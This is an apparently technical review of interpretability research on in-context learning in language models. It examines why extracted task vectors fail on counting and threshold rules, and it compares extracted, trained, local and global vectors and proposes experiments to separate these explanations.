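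One result counts against the query-side explanation. When Shan and colleagues removed the instructions that opened the prompt, the average state at each record position (first, second and so on) stayed similar. The models seemed to track the records without knowing that they would have to count them. However, the records stood out from the essays around them, so a model could notice the repetition unprompted. By contrast, a list such as "snake, gold, indigo" doesn't indicate whether to track colours, animals or words. It is also uncertain whether the models used this running count, because pushing the last record's state up or down along the direction that encoded the count did not reliably change the answer.

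Dai and Fan (2026), in *A Minimal Probe of Task Modeling in Language Models*, had more success in changing the answer. They had models count strings of identical items and edited the hidden states of six open models. In three of the six, shifting the count information at every item, from the middle layers up, moved the answer in the intended direction. Similar edits at the last token had almost no effect. They also replaced the states of the last eight to twelve items with those from a sequence of a different length and let the model continue counting. gpt-oss-20b continued exactly from the other sequence's count in 10 of 13 cases, and two larger models did so in 9 of 20 and 7 of 18. In these models, the count builds up at the items, where a task vector inserted at the last token cannot change it.

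Current models can easily count three items. Dai and Fan measured how long a string could get before a model miscounted at least half the time. Across 205 models, the median was 50 items and the highest was 627. Claude Fable 5, a frontier model, reached 317 and then failed within a narrow band of lengths. Counting only some of the items is harder. When the six open models had to count targets among distractors and answer immediately, they were right only 10% to 48% of the time, though they easily handled the same counts when every item was identical. Li and colleagues' lists also mix targets with distractors, so the hard part there is probably choosing which words to count.

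A model can represent the correct count and still answer wrongly. In *List Counting Failures Are Not One Phenomenon*, Ait Hou, Mankarious and colleagues (2026) asked seven models for the number of items in lists of 3 to 15. They trained a linear probe to predict the count from the hidden state at the answer position. When a model answered wrongly, the probe still recovered the true count 85% to 96% of the time, compared with about 7% for a probe trained on shuffled counts. *Repeated-Token Counting Reveals a Dissociation Between Representations and Outputs* (2026) likewise attributes errors in counting repeated tokens to a "routing failure".

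A patched run could fail in the same way, by forming the right count but not expressing it. The query-side explanation would then be wrong, because the later layers would have counted unmarked words. Applying a probe like Ait Hou and colleagues' to the last token of patched runs would help separate the two possibilities.

### Word length and item position

The query-side explanation has to allow for tasks that need detail from the query but don't fail, as two of Li and colleagues' tasks show. Giving the length of "negotiate" requires information about that particular word, and giving the position of the colour in "monkey, oryx, white" requires the model to compare all three words. Neither task met their definition of hard to transfer in Gemma 3 or Qwen3.

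Word length fits the explanation if the model has memorised how long common words are, because the later layers could then look up the length. Testing the model on invented words, whose lengths it can't have memorised, would show whether this is right.

Item position is a harder case, because the model has to tell colours from animals after it receives the task. But each list contains only one colour, so a head at the last token can find it the way Sen Sharma and colleagues' filter heads find a fruit. The same researchers also saw signs that the middle-layer states at the end of the prompt contain the chosen item's place in the list, so the same lookup may also provide the answer "third".

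The explanation fits both cases only if it is restricted to say that receiving the task late is enough when the answer depends on one word the model can find, but not when the model has to combine several matching words. If this is right, a task vector should do better on lists with one colour than on lists with two or three. The task of saying whether a list contains any colour should also transfer well, because one match is enough to answer it.

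### A vector that changes with the query

An ordinary task vector is the same for every query. Kwon and colleagues compared a constant vector with vectors that depend on the query, using Llama 3.1 8B and 30 demonstrations. They first ran each query without demonstrations and took the last token's state at the final layer. They then added to this state either a constant vector, a linear function of the state, or the output of a small neural network applied to the state. The table gives average accuracy over eight benchmarks.

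| Condition | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| No demonstrations, nothing added | 63.48% |
| Constant | 55.72% |
| Linear function of the query's state | 75.21% |
| Small neural network | 77.74% |
| Demonstrations in the prompt | 82.66% |

Much of the almost 20-point gap between the constant and the linear function comes from the choice of layer, so the gap alone doesn't show that one fixed vector is inadequate. At the final layer, only the model's output step remains, so a constant raises or lowers each label's score by the same amount for every query. If a fixed vector is inserted earlier, the remaining layers can combine it with different queries in different ways. The ordinary task vector, which Hendel and colleagues' method inserts at a middle layer, reached 70.75% on the same model and benchmarks, only about 4.5 points behind the linear function.

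The benchmarks are also unlike counting tasks. The model classifies texts by topic in AGNews and DBPedia, by sentiment in MR, SST-2 and SST-5, and by whether they are hateful in HateSpeech18. In Subj it separates subjective from objective sentences, and in TREC it sorts questions by the kind of answer they need. Kwon and colleagues did try two numerical tasks, in which the model had to predict a number from examples, but neither involves picking out and counting words in the query. On linear regression, the average squared error was 5.13 with the linear function, 5.97 with the ordinary task vector and 3.97 with demonstrations.

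For these classification tasks, the comparison is mild evidence that the model doesn't have to know the task while it reads the query. The linear function uses the state the model reaches after reading the query without demonstrations, and it closes 61% of the gap between zero-shot and few-shot accuracy, so most of what the model needs must already be in that state. The same method could test counting. If a function trained on many lists could not recover the number of colours from that state, the model probably doesn't work out the number until it knows the task.

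### The test that would decide it

The most direct test would block attention within an ordinary few-shot counting prompt:

1. Stop every token of the final query, including the "Q" and the commas, from attending to the demonstrations at any layer. The commas matter because they could otherwise pass information about the task to the words after them.
2. Leave the last token free to attend to both the demonstrations and the query.
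3. Measure accuracy on counting, and compare it with accuracy on capitals and item position under the same blocking.

If the query-side explanation is right, counting should get much worse while the other two tasks change little. A drop on all three tasks would suggest that the blocking had disrupted the model in general. The reverse test would let the query's words attend to the demonstrations but block every later token from doing so. If the model still counted well, that would show that the query's words can pass on everything the last token needs.

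A second experiment could try to repair the patched run. Researchers would insert the task vector as usual and also replace the states of "snake", "gold" and "indigo" with states saved from a few-shot run on the same list. If performance recovered, that would show that these states contained something the vector lacked. It would be weaker evidence than the blocking test, because the saved states might already hold part of the count.

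None of these studies includes the blocking test on few-shot counting. Sen Sharma and colleagues came closest when they replaced item states, but they gave the task as a written question and asked for one item instead of a total. Hendel and colleagues blocked attention, but their purpose was to keep the dummy query out of the vector. If the model still counted correctly under the blocking test, it would be able to count at the last token, using words it had read without knowing the task. The failure would then have to come from the vector or from how researchers insert it.

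## Would a better-made vector succeed?

When researchers copy a vector out of a few-shot counting run, it fails to restore the task. It doesn't follow that every vector would fail. Let Acc(θ) be a model's accuracy on bare prompts with the vector θ inserted at a given token and layer. The counting results show that

Acc(θ extracted from a few-shot run) is low.

A much stronger claim is that

the maximum of Acc(θ), over all possible θ, is low.

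That would mean no vector inserted there could make the later layers count, including vectors the model would never produce by itself. One working vector, found by any method, would refute this. Researchers have tried several ways to make better vectors, but mostly on tasks that are much easier to transfer than counting.

### Averaging, and adding instead of overwriting

A simple improvement is to average the arrow's hidden state over many prompts for the same task, which is how task vectors are usually made, according to *Scaling sparse feature circuit finding for in-context learning* (2025). Each saved state carries traces of its own demonstrations and dummy query. If these traces are independent, averaging n states divides their variance by n. For counting, averaging over dummy lists with one, two and three colours would also leave a blend of counts instead of one particular wrong number.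 But an average can only keep what the states have in common, so if none of them contains a usable method for counting, the average won't either.

Averaging hasn't been enough so far. Todd and colleagues' plain average barely helped GPT-J, and Nadaf's vectors, averaged over 15 prompts, still recovered little of the ability to spell words backwards. Longer prompts may also make vectors more consistent. Li and colleagues found that in Gemma 3, vectors from different prompts for the same task generally varied less as the number of demonstrations rose, but counting still failed with 32 demonstrations. In some Qwen3 models the variance tended to increase, so averaging might help more in those models.

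Li and colleagues added function vectors to Qwen3's state instead of overwriting it, and counting remained hard. These vectors also come from few-shot runs, so their failure is more evidence against extraction, but it leaves open whether some other vector would work. The usual way of choosing heads may also be poorly suited to counting. It tests heads one at a time, which ignores how they depend on one another, as *Task Vectors, Learned Not Extracted* (Yang, Cho and colleagues, 2025) points out. If two heads raised the probability of the right count only when both were active, each would look useless when tested alone, and the function vector would leave both out.

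### Weighting the heads by gradient descent

Saglam, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Task Representations from In-Context Learning*, avoided this choice by using every head and learning how much each should contribute. For each layer they computed

v = ω₁a₁ + ω₂a₂ + … + ωⱼaⱼ

where a₁ to aⱼ are the average outputs of that layer's heads on prompts for the task, and the ω's are adjustable weights. They set the weights by gradient descent, which repeatedly changes them in whatever direction reduces the model's error. In GPT-J, each task required 448 weights, one per head, while the model itself stayed fixed. During training they shuffled the answers in the demonstrations, so the model had to rely on the vectors to identify the task. The method inserts a different vector at every layer, so its successes don't show that a single vector is enough.

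Without demonstrations, GPT-J averaged 41% accuracy over 15 language tasks with the head-weighted vectors, 26% with an ordinary task vector and 24% with a function vector. None of the tasks involves counting or arithmetic. The closest to the algorithmic tasks are three that ask for the person, place or organisation named in a sentence, and one that asks for the letter of the correct answer from five options. The table also includes translation into French, which was hard to transfer in Qwen3.

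| Task, GPT-J | No vector | Task vector | Function vector | Head-weighted vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in a sentence | 5.5% | 47.8% | 48.8% | 58.2% |
| Place in a sentence | 6.6% | 27.2% | 37.9% | 27.3% |
| Organisation in a sentence | 21.9% | 46.6% | 48.8% | 64.1% |
| Letter of the correct answer | 10.2% | 22.0% | 23.0% | 41.0% |
| English to French | 0.0% | 25.4% | 23.4% | 53.5% |

Guessing would score 20% on the multiple-choice task. The two extracted vectors barely exceeded that, so they may have conveyed little more than the instruction to answer with a letter. The head-weighted vectors scored about twice as high. Accuracy on French also doubled, so extraction had missed much of what GPT-J could do. These scores can't be converted into recovery ratios because the few-shot prompts used for comparison had shuffled answers.

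Saglam and colleagues also ran experiments without text, using small GPT-2 models trained from scratch to predict a function's output from examples. The functions were linear functions of 20 inputs, linear functions in which only three of the 20 inputs mattered, and small neural networks. The researchers kept the demonstrations but made the prompts longer than any the models had trained on, which made the models' predictions worse. With head-weighted vectors, the error on long prompts stayed close to the lowest error at the trained length. Function vectors helped somewhat, but only on linear functions.

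The researchers also measured how far the final hidden states on the longest prompts were from those at the trained length. At best, the vectors cut this distance from 1.10 to 0.30 for linear functions, from 1.11 to 0.10 for linear functions with three active inputs, and from 0.10 to 0.01 for neural networks. However, the prompts still contained the demonstrations, so the models could work out the function from them. The vectors may have helped the models handle long prompts without encoding the function. Saglam and colleagues argue that this was not just fine-tuning, because their method had only 96 adjustable numbers, while a standard fine-tuning method with about 196,000 brought no notable improvement. That makes the small set of head weights more impressive, but it doesn't show that the vectors would work in a prompt without demonstrations.

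### Training the vector directly

Yang and colleagues dropped extraction altogether. They added a vector θ to the last token's hidden state in a bare prompt and used gradient descent to minimise

−log p(y | x, θ)

where x is a query and y its correct answer. The loss falls as the model gives the correct answer a higher probability. The model's weights stay fixed, so in Llama 3.1 8B training adjusts only the 4,096 numbers in θ. For antonyms, the researchers trained on 240 word pairs, used another 160 to decide when to stop, and tested the vector on 400 new ones.

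The table gives the average accuracy over seven tasks, with the vector inserted at the middle layer. Three of the tasks were naming capital cities, giving antonyms, and giving a word's first letter in upper case. The other four were classification tasks: film-review sentiment (SST-2), question type (TREC), and whether one sentence follows from another (SNLI and RTE).

| Model | Extracted task vector | Function vector | Trained vector |
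|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 42.6% | 19.5% | 78.7% |
| Llama 2 7B | 38.3% | 51.8% | 82.5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 31.7% | 33.3% | 76.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.8% | 37.3% | 83.5% |
| Llama 2 13B | 27.7% | 41.6% | 80.3% |

With eight demonstrations in the prompt, Llama 3.1 8B scored just under 80%, so the trained vector did slightly better than the demonstrations. Among larger models, the trained vector's recovery ratio was 100% for Yi 34B, 95% for Llama 3 70B and 88% for Qwen2.5 32B. The middle layer may not have been the best one for the extracted vectors, but in Llama 3.1 8B the trained vector beat them at every layer.

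On these tasks, then, the extracted vectors' low scores don't reflect a limit on what one vector can do. But the trained vector differs from the extracted one in more than noise. It can contain information from hundreds of correct answers rather than eight demonstrations, and training doesn't require it to resemble a state from a few-shot run. It still shows what the later layers can do when given a suitable vector, which is what the stronger claim is about.

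The seven tasks include no counting, lists or arithmetic. Only one uses a letter-level rule (giving the capitalised first letter), and Yang and colleagues report its score only as part of the average. Even a perfect score on that task would be weak evidence about the hard cases, because extracted vectors already do well on similar tasks.

### How later layers use a trained vector

An attention head multiplies what it reads from each token by a fixed matrix, its OV circuit, before passing the result on. If θ is in the last token's state, each later head's output there gains a term

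c × Mθ

where M is the head's matrix and c is the weight it gives to the last token. Yang and colleagues added up Mθ over all the later heads, scaled the sum to the length of θ, and inserted it in place of θ. This restored much of the improvement in five of eight models, but not in Llama 2 7B, Llama 2 13B or Llama 3 70B. In all eight, disabling the 10% of later heads that mattered most for the answer reduced accuracy far more than disabling a random 10%. Many of the important heads were in the layers just above the insertion point.

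They then studied sentiment classification more closely. The vector's effect on the final hidden state was close to Wθ, where the matrix W is the same for every review. W can be split into a rotation and a stretch. When the vector is inserted at an early layer, its direction has no obvious relation to the answers, and later layers rotate it towards "positive" and "negative". A vector inserted late already points towards those words, and the remaining layers mainly stretch it.

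A change that is the same for every review can make "positive" and "negative" more likely than other words, but the choice between them has to come from what the model has already computed about the review. Yang and colleagues tested the linear account by constructing a vector to raise the scores of both labels together, and at most layers it did about as well as the trained one. Much of a sentiment vector's effect may therefore be to make the model answer with one of the two labels. A counting vector that worked only in this way would make the model answer "one", "two" or "three", but the answer would be correct only if the right number were already available at the last token.

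Another result fits this reading. The vector trained on SNLI scored 46.2% on RTE, which shares the answers "true" and "false", and at most 1.3% on the other five tasks. Yang and colleagues take this as evidence that how well a vector works on a new task depends on shared answers. Since guessing on RTE would score 50%, the vector may have conveyed the possible answers without any rule for choosing between them.

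However, sentiment is an easy case for this mechanism because a model can judge a review while reading it, whatever task it has been given. The linear description doesn't rule out a vector starting a longer computation on another task. For instance, a vector could change which tokens the later heads attend to, and that change could depend on the query.

### Training the model to form a vector

*Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* takes the opposite approach and changes the model. The experiments use transformers with as few as three layers, trained from scratch on examples of linear functions:

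y = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₆x₆

The six weights, w₁ to w₆, define the task and change from prompt to prompt. With extracted vectors, the average squared error was about 0.25, compared with about 1.2 for random prediction, so the vectors contained much of the information about the task, but less than the demonstrations did. They appeared when the prompt began with a placeholder token, where the researchers could later insert the vector, but not when an extra token separated each input from its output, as the arrow does in Hendel and colleagues' prompts. So in these small models the vector comes before the query, and the model can use it while reading the inputs.

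Deeper models, with up to eight layers, did not reliably form clearer vectors. The paper suggests that they spread the task information over several layers, or solve for the function directly in one pass with less need for a stored description. To counter this, the researchers added a second term, the task vector prompting loss, to the training objective. The usual term penalises errors on few-shot prompts, and the new one penalises errors on prompts that contain only the query and a vector taken from a chosen layer. This trains the model to form a good vector at that layer and to use it. The resulting vectors worked about as well as prompting with many demonstrations, and few-shot performance stayed about the same.

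For linear functions, this is good evidence that weak extraction can result from ordinary training. With the same function and basic architecture, a single vector became sufficient once the training loss rewarded it. But the added loss also changes the layers that use the vector, so although the result shows that a model can learn to rely on one vector, it doesn't show that Gemma 3 or Qwen3 could count if given the right one.

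The range of tasks was also narrow. In one of the other tasks, which is arithmetic, the model has to turn a number x into the remainder of ax + b after division by 1,000. There are nine possible rules, since a is 1, 2 or 3 and b is 0, 1 or 2. The model can learn the multiplication, addition and remainder in its weights, so a vector only needs to encode which of the nine rules applies, which takes a little over three bits.

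### How much a vector can store

The opposite worry is that a complicated rule might not fit into one vector. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give an upper limit on how much text would fit:

number of tokens ≤ d × b / log₂|V|

where d is the number of entries in the vector, b the bits per entry and |V| the size of the vocabulary. Llama 3.1 8B has 4,096 entries, and at 16 bits each they hold 65,536 bits. Choosing one token from its vocabulary of 128,256 takes about 17 bits, so the limit is roughly 3,860 tokens.

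To measure how much information a model can use from one vector, Kuratov and colleagues placed a trainable vector before a passage and adjusted it until the frozen model could predict the passage. They counted a passage as stored if the model predicted at least 99% of its tokens correctly. With Llama 3.1 8B, one vector could store 1,568 tokens of text from books or 792 tokens of random words. Knowledge of English helps little in predicting random words, so the vector itself must have held a large amount of information. By contrast, a ten-token instruction, more than enough for "count the colours in the list", takes at most 170 bits. Lack of space is therefore a poor explanation for the counting failures.

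A vector that stores an instruction might still not make the model follow it. To reproduce a passage, the model runs through all its layers once per token and only has to predict the next token each time. In Kuratov and colleagues' scoring, it also had the correct earlier tokens as input. A patched model has to do all the counting in one pass, using only the layers above the insertion point. A vector could hold the words "count the colours" in a form that the model can write out but that doesn't affect how it processes a list. Writing the instruction out and then following it would take extra tokens and passes, which a single-answer test doesn't allow.

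The vectors also enter the model at different places. Kuratov and colleagues put theirs before the text at the bottom layer, so every later token could attend to it from the first layer, whereas an ordinary task vector comes after the query. They also trained a separate vector for each passage, and they note that the vectors' usefulness for other tasks still needs study.

### What a trained counting vector would show

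Neither Yang and colleagues nor Saglam and colleagues trained vectors for counting, but the experiment would be easy to run. Li and colleagues' counting tasks have 512 queries each, enough to train on as many examples as the antonym vector had and still test on new ones. Separate runs would train the vector at the last token, as usual, and at a token before the list. Yang and colleagues have shown that a trained vector can work away from the end of the prompt. At the fourth token, it averaged 78.4% in Llama 3.1 8B, compared with 2.2% for an extracted task vector. How well this works varies between models. In Qwen2.5 32B, the trained vector's score fell from 75.6% at the last token to 36.0% at the fourth.

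| Trained at the last token | Trained before the list | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds | Either result | One vector is enough after the list; extraction did not supply it |
| Fails | Succeeds | One vector is enough, but the model needs it while reading the list |
| Fails | Fails | The model may need more than one vector, or training may not have found a good one |

If a trained vector succeeded at the last token, it would refute the claim that no single vector can work there and seriously weaken the query-side explanation. It would not show that the model uses such a vector in an ordinary few-shot run, because training might have found a state that demonstrations never produce.

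A success would need to be checked for shortcuts. If the same few colours appeared in training and testing, the vector might depend on those particular words, so the test lists should contain new ones. Testing on lists of four or five words would show whether the method works beyond the cases in training, provided the model can count those lists from demonstrations. The score would also have to be well above chance.

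A failure would prove less, because gradient descent can miss a vector that exists. It would be more convincing if the same procedure succeeded on naming the position of the colour, if training from several starting points gave the same result, and if other layers did no better. If the vector produced correct counts on the training lists but not on new ones, it would have overfitted, and more examples might fix that. Failure even on the training lists would be much stronger evidence that one vector at that position is not enough.

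## Does the model have to keep reading the demonstrations?

A task vector can work only if a single hidden state, at some layer, contains all the information that later layers need from the demonstrations. On some tasks, that information may instead stay spread across the demonstrations, and the last token may attend to whichever parts are relevant to the query. Copying the last token's state into a prompt without demonstrations, even exactly, would then leave the later layers without some of the information they need.

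Nearest-neighbour matching is a simple example, which Hendel and colleagues mention as one way a model might learn from its prompt. The model finds the demonstration most similar to the query and repeats its answer, without forming a rule. The last token's state contains little about the task until the match is made, and then it contains the answer to one particular query. A vector extracted with a dummy query would therefore contain either too little information or the dummy query's answer, whichever layer the researchers chose.

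This explanation differs from the query-side one, in which the model has to know the task while it reads the query. Here the model could read the query without knowing the task, but it would need the demonstrations afterwards. A trained vector might still succeed as a substitute for the demonstrations.

### Why a threshold takes several examples

Zheng and colleagues (final version 2026) looked for this pattern in rules that no single demonstration can reveal. In their main task, the correct answer is 1 if a string is longer than five characters and 0 otherwise, as in the prompt "cat is 0. monkeys is 1. dog is". They compared this task with naming a country's capital.

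"China is Beijing" is almost enough to identify the capital task, because the model has already learned that Beijing is China's capital. "Cat is 0" narrows down the rule much less. It fits a rule that always gives 0 and a cutoff at any length from three upwards. Adding "monkeys is 1" rules out many of these possibilities but leaves strings of four, five and six letters undecided. A five-letter string labelled 0 and a six-letter string labelled 1 would place the cutoff between five and six letters.

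LLaMA 7B's accuracy is consistent with this reasoning. In an earlier version of the work, *Distributed Rule Vectors is A Key Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2024), Zheng, Ma and colleagues reported that one demonstration raised accuracy on capitals from 0 to 70%, and that more demonstrations added little. On the string rule, accuracy passed 80% only after more than seven demonstrations.

But a model could need several examples to find the rule and still not have to keep reading them. The rule is a single number, the cutoff, and a model could work it out by simple addition. Suppose each demonstration adds one vote to every cutoff it fits. After a three-letter 0, a seven-letter 1, a five-letter 0 and a six-letter 1, the rule "longer than five" has four votes and no other cutoff has more than three. The model could store these totals at the last token and apply the winning cutoff to any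 query. It takes experiments to find out whether language models do anything like this.

### What the answer tokens contain

In a demonstration, the answer token comes after the input, so its hidden state can combine the two. *Label Words are Anchors* (2023), an earlier study of classification, found that these tokens gather information from the demonstrations in the early layers and that later layers extract it from them. Blocking the gathering step in early layers did significant damage. Zheng and colleagues call the state at each answer token a local task vector and the ordinary task vector the global one.

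They first measured saliency, which multiplies each attention weight by the effect that a small change in it would have on the model's error. At layer 14 of LLaMA 7B's 32 layers, the highest scores on both tasks were for attention from the final "is" to the answer tokens. On capitals, the later demonstrations had higher scores, which may mean that they already contained information from the earlier ones. The string rule showed no such trend. Saliency is only an estimate of importance, and results from one layer can't show whether the last token keeps attending to the demonstrations in later layers.

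Next, Zheng and colleagues deleted answer tokens by setting their hidden states to zero or to random values. Accuracy on the capitals task held up until every answer token was deleted, while accuracy on the string rule fell gradually with each deletion. They conclude that the string rule depends on information distributed over many tokens.

The result can be explained more simply. Deleting a demonstration's answer token is much like removing the demonstration, and the model needs more demonstrations for the string rule than for capitals. Accuracy would therefore fall gradually even if the last token gathered all the evidence into one state, because that state would be based on fewer demonstrations. The deletions show that the model uses many demonstrations, but not that it has to keep reading them.

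In a third experiment, Zheng and colleagues examined what the local vectors contain. The length of each demonstration's string was easiest to read from them at layer 2 and became harder in later layers, while the label stayed easy to read throughout. Removing the ten directions that best captured string length did serious damage in the early layers but very little from about layer 13 onwards. They infer that by then the local vectors hold a more abstract form of the rule. The last token may also have already received the information it needed by layer 13, in which case changing the answer tokens in later layers would make little difference.

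Accuracy by layer fits that second possibility. When Zheng and colleagues applied the logit lens to the last token, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers on both tasks, so the string rule doesn't seem to need much more depth than the capitals task. If the two tasks differ, it is probably because what the model takes from the demonstrations depends more on the query for the string rule, not because the model reads them for longer.

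### One global vector against many local ones

The main experiment compares two kinds of patching. For the global vector, Zheng and colleagues patched the state of the final "is" into a bare prompt, as Hendel and colleagues did with the arrow. For the local vectors, they copied the state of every answer token into the matching position of a second prompt, which had the same number of demonstrations but different inputs and random labels, so that it didn't reveal the rule.

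They used four threshold rules. Two depend on string length, one using strings of only "a" and "b" (simple strings) and the other using strings of any upper- and lower-case letters (complex strings). The digit rule gives 1 for digits of five or more, and the two-dimensional rule gives 1 when the second of two numbers is at least as large as the first. Prompts for the capitals task had four demonstrations and those for the threshold rules had eight, though they also tested the two-dimensional rule with 16. The table gives two scores for each kind of vector, the first for vectors from a single prompt and the second for vectors averaged over many prompts. These figures are from the 2026 version, and some differ from the 2024 version.

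| Model and task | Few-shot | Global: single / averaged | Local: single / averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B, simple string | 0.79 | 0.49 / 0.63 | 0.66 / 0.58 |
| LLaMA 7B, complex string | 0.80 | 0.55 / 0.56 | 0.65 / 0.61 |
| LLaMA 7B, digit | 0.69 | 0.63 / 0.57 | 0.65 / 0.68 |
| LLaMA 7B, two-dimensional (16) | 0.67 | 0.53 / 0.49 | 0.55 / 0.52 |
| LLaMA 7B, capitals | 0.86 | 0.83 / 0.92 | 0.80 / 0.83 |
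| LLaMA 3 8B, simple string | 0.83 | 0.63 / 0.65 | 0.72 / 0.66 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, two-dimensional (16) | 0.73 | 0.54 / 0.56 | 0.66 / 0.60 |
| LLaMA 3 8B, capitals | 0.92 | 0.90 / 0.91 | 0.88 / 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, simple string | 0.85 | 0.66 / 0.67 | 0.74 / 0.68 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, two-dimensional (16) | 0.75 | 0.56 / 0.57 | 0.67 / 0.61 |
| Qwen2.5 7B, capitals | 0.93 | 0.91 / 0.92 | 0.89 / 0.90 |

On capitals, one vector does about as well as the demonstrations in all three models. On the string rules it falls well short, and the local vectors do better. They also improved as the researchers patched more of them. The layers differed too. On capitals, local vectors worked best at layers 6 to 10 and the global vector at layers 12 to 15. Zheng and colleagues take this as a sign that the local vectors form first and then merge into the global one. They saw no such merging on the string rule. (The local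 vectors also did better on a small arithmetic test, by 0.61 to 0.50.)

### How much the comparison proves

The gaps are modest after subtracting the guessing rate. On simple strings in LLaMA 7B, few-shot accuracy is 29 points above the 50% guessing rate, while the best local score is 16 points above it and the best global score is 13. The local vectors recover 55% of what the demonstrations add, and the global vector recovers 45%. In LLaMA 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, the local vectors recover about two thirds and the global vector a little under half. A single vector evidently carries some of the rule, but even eight local vectors miss part of it.

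The two kinds of patching also use different prompts, which favours the local vectors. Zheng and colleagues counted any answer other than 0 or 1 as wrong, and when global patching failed, the model's top choice was often another token. Local patching is less prone to this error because its prompt, unlike the bare prompt used for global patching, still contains dummy demonstrations. Their labels are random but show that the answer should be 0 or 1.

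This could account for much of the gap. If a quarter of the answers behind LLaMA 7B's single-prompt global score of 0.49 were neither 0 nor 1, the model would have been right on 65% of the remaining queries, almost the local score. Comparing only the probabilities of 0 and 1 or inserting the global vector into the same dummy prompt would remove the problem. Even then, the local patch would have the advantage of inserting eight vectors instead of one.

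The antonym results suggest that the global procedure can fail even when the task is simple. In Pythia 2.8B, the global vector scored at most 0.13 on antonyms, while the local vectors reached 0.73 and the demonstrations 0.70. One good example is usually enough to identify the antonym task, so the need to combine examples can't explain the global vector's low score. Hendel and colleagues' vector scored 0.68 on antonyms in the same model. The prompt format may partly explain the difference, because Hendel and colleagues put an arrow before the answer where Zheng and colleagues put "is", and "happy is" has many natural continuations.

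Local vectors also don't score higher consistently. If we take the better of the single and averaged scores for each kind of vector across the nine models Zheng and colleagues tested, local vectors scored higher in 15 of the 18 comparisons on string length. On the digit and two-dimensional rules, they scored higher in 15 of 27, with one tie.

Vicuna 7B, a version of LLaMA tuned for conversation, is the clearest exception. On the two-dimensional rule, it scored 0.80 with its averaged global vector, but only 0.57 with eight demonstrations and 0.58 with 16. On the digit rule, it scored 0.78 with the vector and 0.71 with demonstrations. The later layers of this model could therefore apply a threshold rule from a single state. Averaging over many prompts may have given the vector more evidence about the rule than any one prompt contains. Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that neither kind of vector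 works in every model and task, and they don't know why.

As further evidence that local vectors hold different parts of a rule, they report that averaging the local vectors within a prompt usually lowered accuracy. But on simple strings in LLaMA 7B accuracy stayed at 0.66, and on capitals it dropped to zero. They would predict the reverse, since they argue that local vectors become alike on capitals and stay different on threshold rules. Averaging probably lowered accuracy for some other reason.

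A more specific test would look at the errors. If the model compares each query with the stored demonstrations, a global vector should often carry the answer to the query it came from. Patched answers would match that query's label more often than chance, and accuracy on new queries would be close to 50%. If the vector held an imprecise cutoff, errors would cluster around strings of five and six letters.

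### Looking up labels in the prompt

Tasks with arbitrary labels give better evidence that models read their demonstrations. In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) studied prompts that label sentences with invented words, such as "bar" for complaints and "foo" for pleasant experiences. They worked mainly with Qwen3 4B, which has 36 layers, and repeated many of the tests in SmolLM3 3B and Llama 3.2 3B.

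They found that each label token works like an entry in a small lookup table. In the middle layers, about twenty attention heads copy the class of the preceding sentence into the label token's state, which already contains the label. Later, about ninety heads compare the query's class with the classes stored at the label tokens, attend to the ones that match, and copy their labels to the last token.

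Attention uses key vectors to select which positions to read from and value vectors to determine what to copy. Two interventions separate these two roles.

1. Gao and Gao replaced one demonstration's sentence with a sentence of the other class and kept its label. They then copied only the label tokens' keys, at layers 21 to 29, from the changed prompt into the original one. This reproduced 82% of the change in the model's preference between the two labels.
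2. They swapped "foo" and "bar" throughout the prompt. Copying only the label tokens' values at the same layers reproduced 86% of the effect.

As a control, replacing a sentence with another of the same class and length hardly changed the answer. The answer therefore depends on the stored class rather than on the particular sentence.

This mechanism would make it hard for a single vector to work. In Qwen3 4B, the lookup happens at layers 21 to 29, after the halfway point. A state taken from the last token at layer 18 would precede the lookup, while one taken after layer 29 would mostly reflect the dummy query's label. In a bare prompt, the later heads would have no label tokens to attend to. Gao and Gao didn't insert task vectors into bare prompts, so this remains a prediction.

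Their results also fit the finding that repeated examples help. The model gave the right label about 20% of the time with one demonstration per class, 60 to 80% with two, and 96% with six. The heads that look up the label respond to a signal that some label has appeared more than once, although one example of each class should logically be enough. Without that signal, they mostly attend to the first token of the prompt and copy nothing useful. So a task may need several demonstrations because of how the model retrieves labels, even when its rule is easy to infer.

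It is less clear whether threshold rules work the same way. The circuit handles classes that the model can already tell apart, such as complaints and compliments or English and Spanish. Gao and Gao report that the model never learned rules about digits, the third letter of a word, or whether a word has an odd or even number of letters, however many demonstrations they gave. When they wrote the missing class information into the label tokens by hand, accuracy rose from 50% to 71%, so the lookup itself could still work. The models Zheng and colleagues tested partly learned a digit rule, with few-shot accuracy of 0.69 in LLaMA 7B and 0.78 in Qwen2.5 7B. Those models may have used a different mechanism, or the two sets of digit rules may not be comparable.

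### When an inserted vector overrides the demonstrations

For simpler tasks, there is direct evidence that the later layers hardly need the demonstrations. Hendel and colleagues gave a model demonstrations of one task and inserted the vector of another, which had the same kind of input but different outputs. For example, the prompt might show "a → b" for the next letter, while the vector came from prompts that showed "a → A". If the later layers relied mainly on the demonstrations, the model should have kept giving the next letter.

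| Demonstrated task | Accuracy on it, no vector inserted | Inserted task | Accuracy on it, with the vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next letter | 0.92 | To upper case | 0.77 |
| Last item of a list | 0.95 | First item of a list | 0.78 |
| Present to past tense | 0.96 | Present tense to "-ing" form | 0.95 |

The model mostly followed the vector, even when the prompt contained contrary examples. This suggests that in ordinary few-shot runs the model also relies mainly on the last token's state for these tasks.

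The demonstrations may have had some influence on the two lower scores. Hendel and colleagues mention this as a possible cause but don't report how many of the errors were correct answers to the demonstrated task. The choice of tasks is a more important limit, because letters, list positions and verb forms are all rules that a model can recognise from one or two examples. Researchers could run the same test on a threshold rule by inserting a vector for "1 if longer than five" into a prompt that shows the labels reversed. If the model followed the visible labels, that would support the view that it looks them up each time.

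Sia, Mueller and Duh (2024), in *Where does In-context Translation Happen in Large Language Models*, gave four models examples of translation between English and French, then blocked all attention to the examples from a chosen layer onwards. Blocking from the first layers ruined the translations. In LLaMA 7B, blocking from around layer 14 for French to English, or layer 18 for English to French, did almost no harm. The model still needed to attend to the sentence it was translating, since blocking attention to that as well harmed the translations unless the blocking began at a much later layer.

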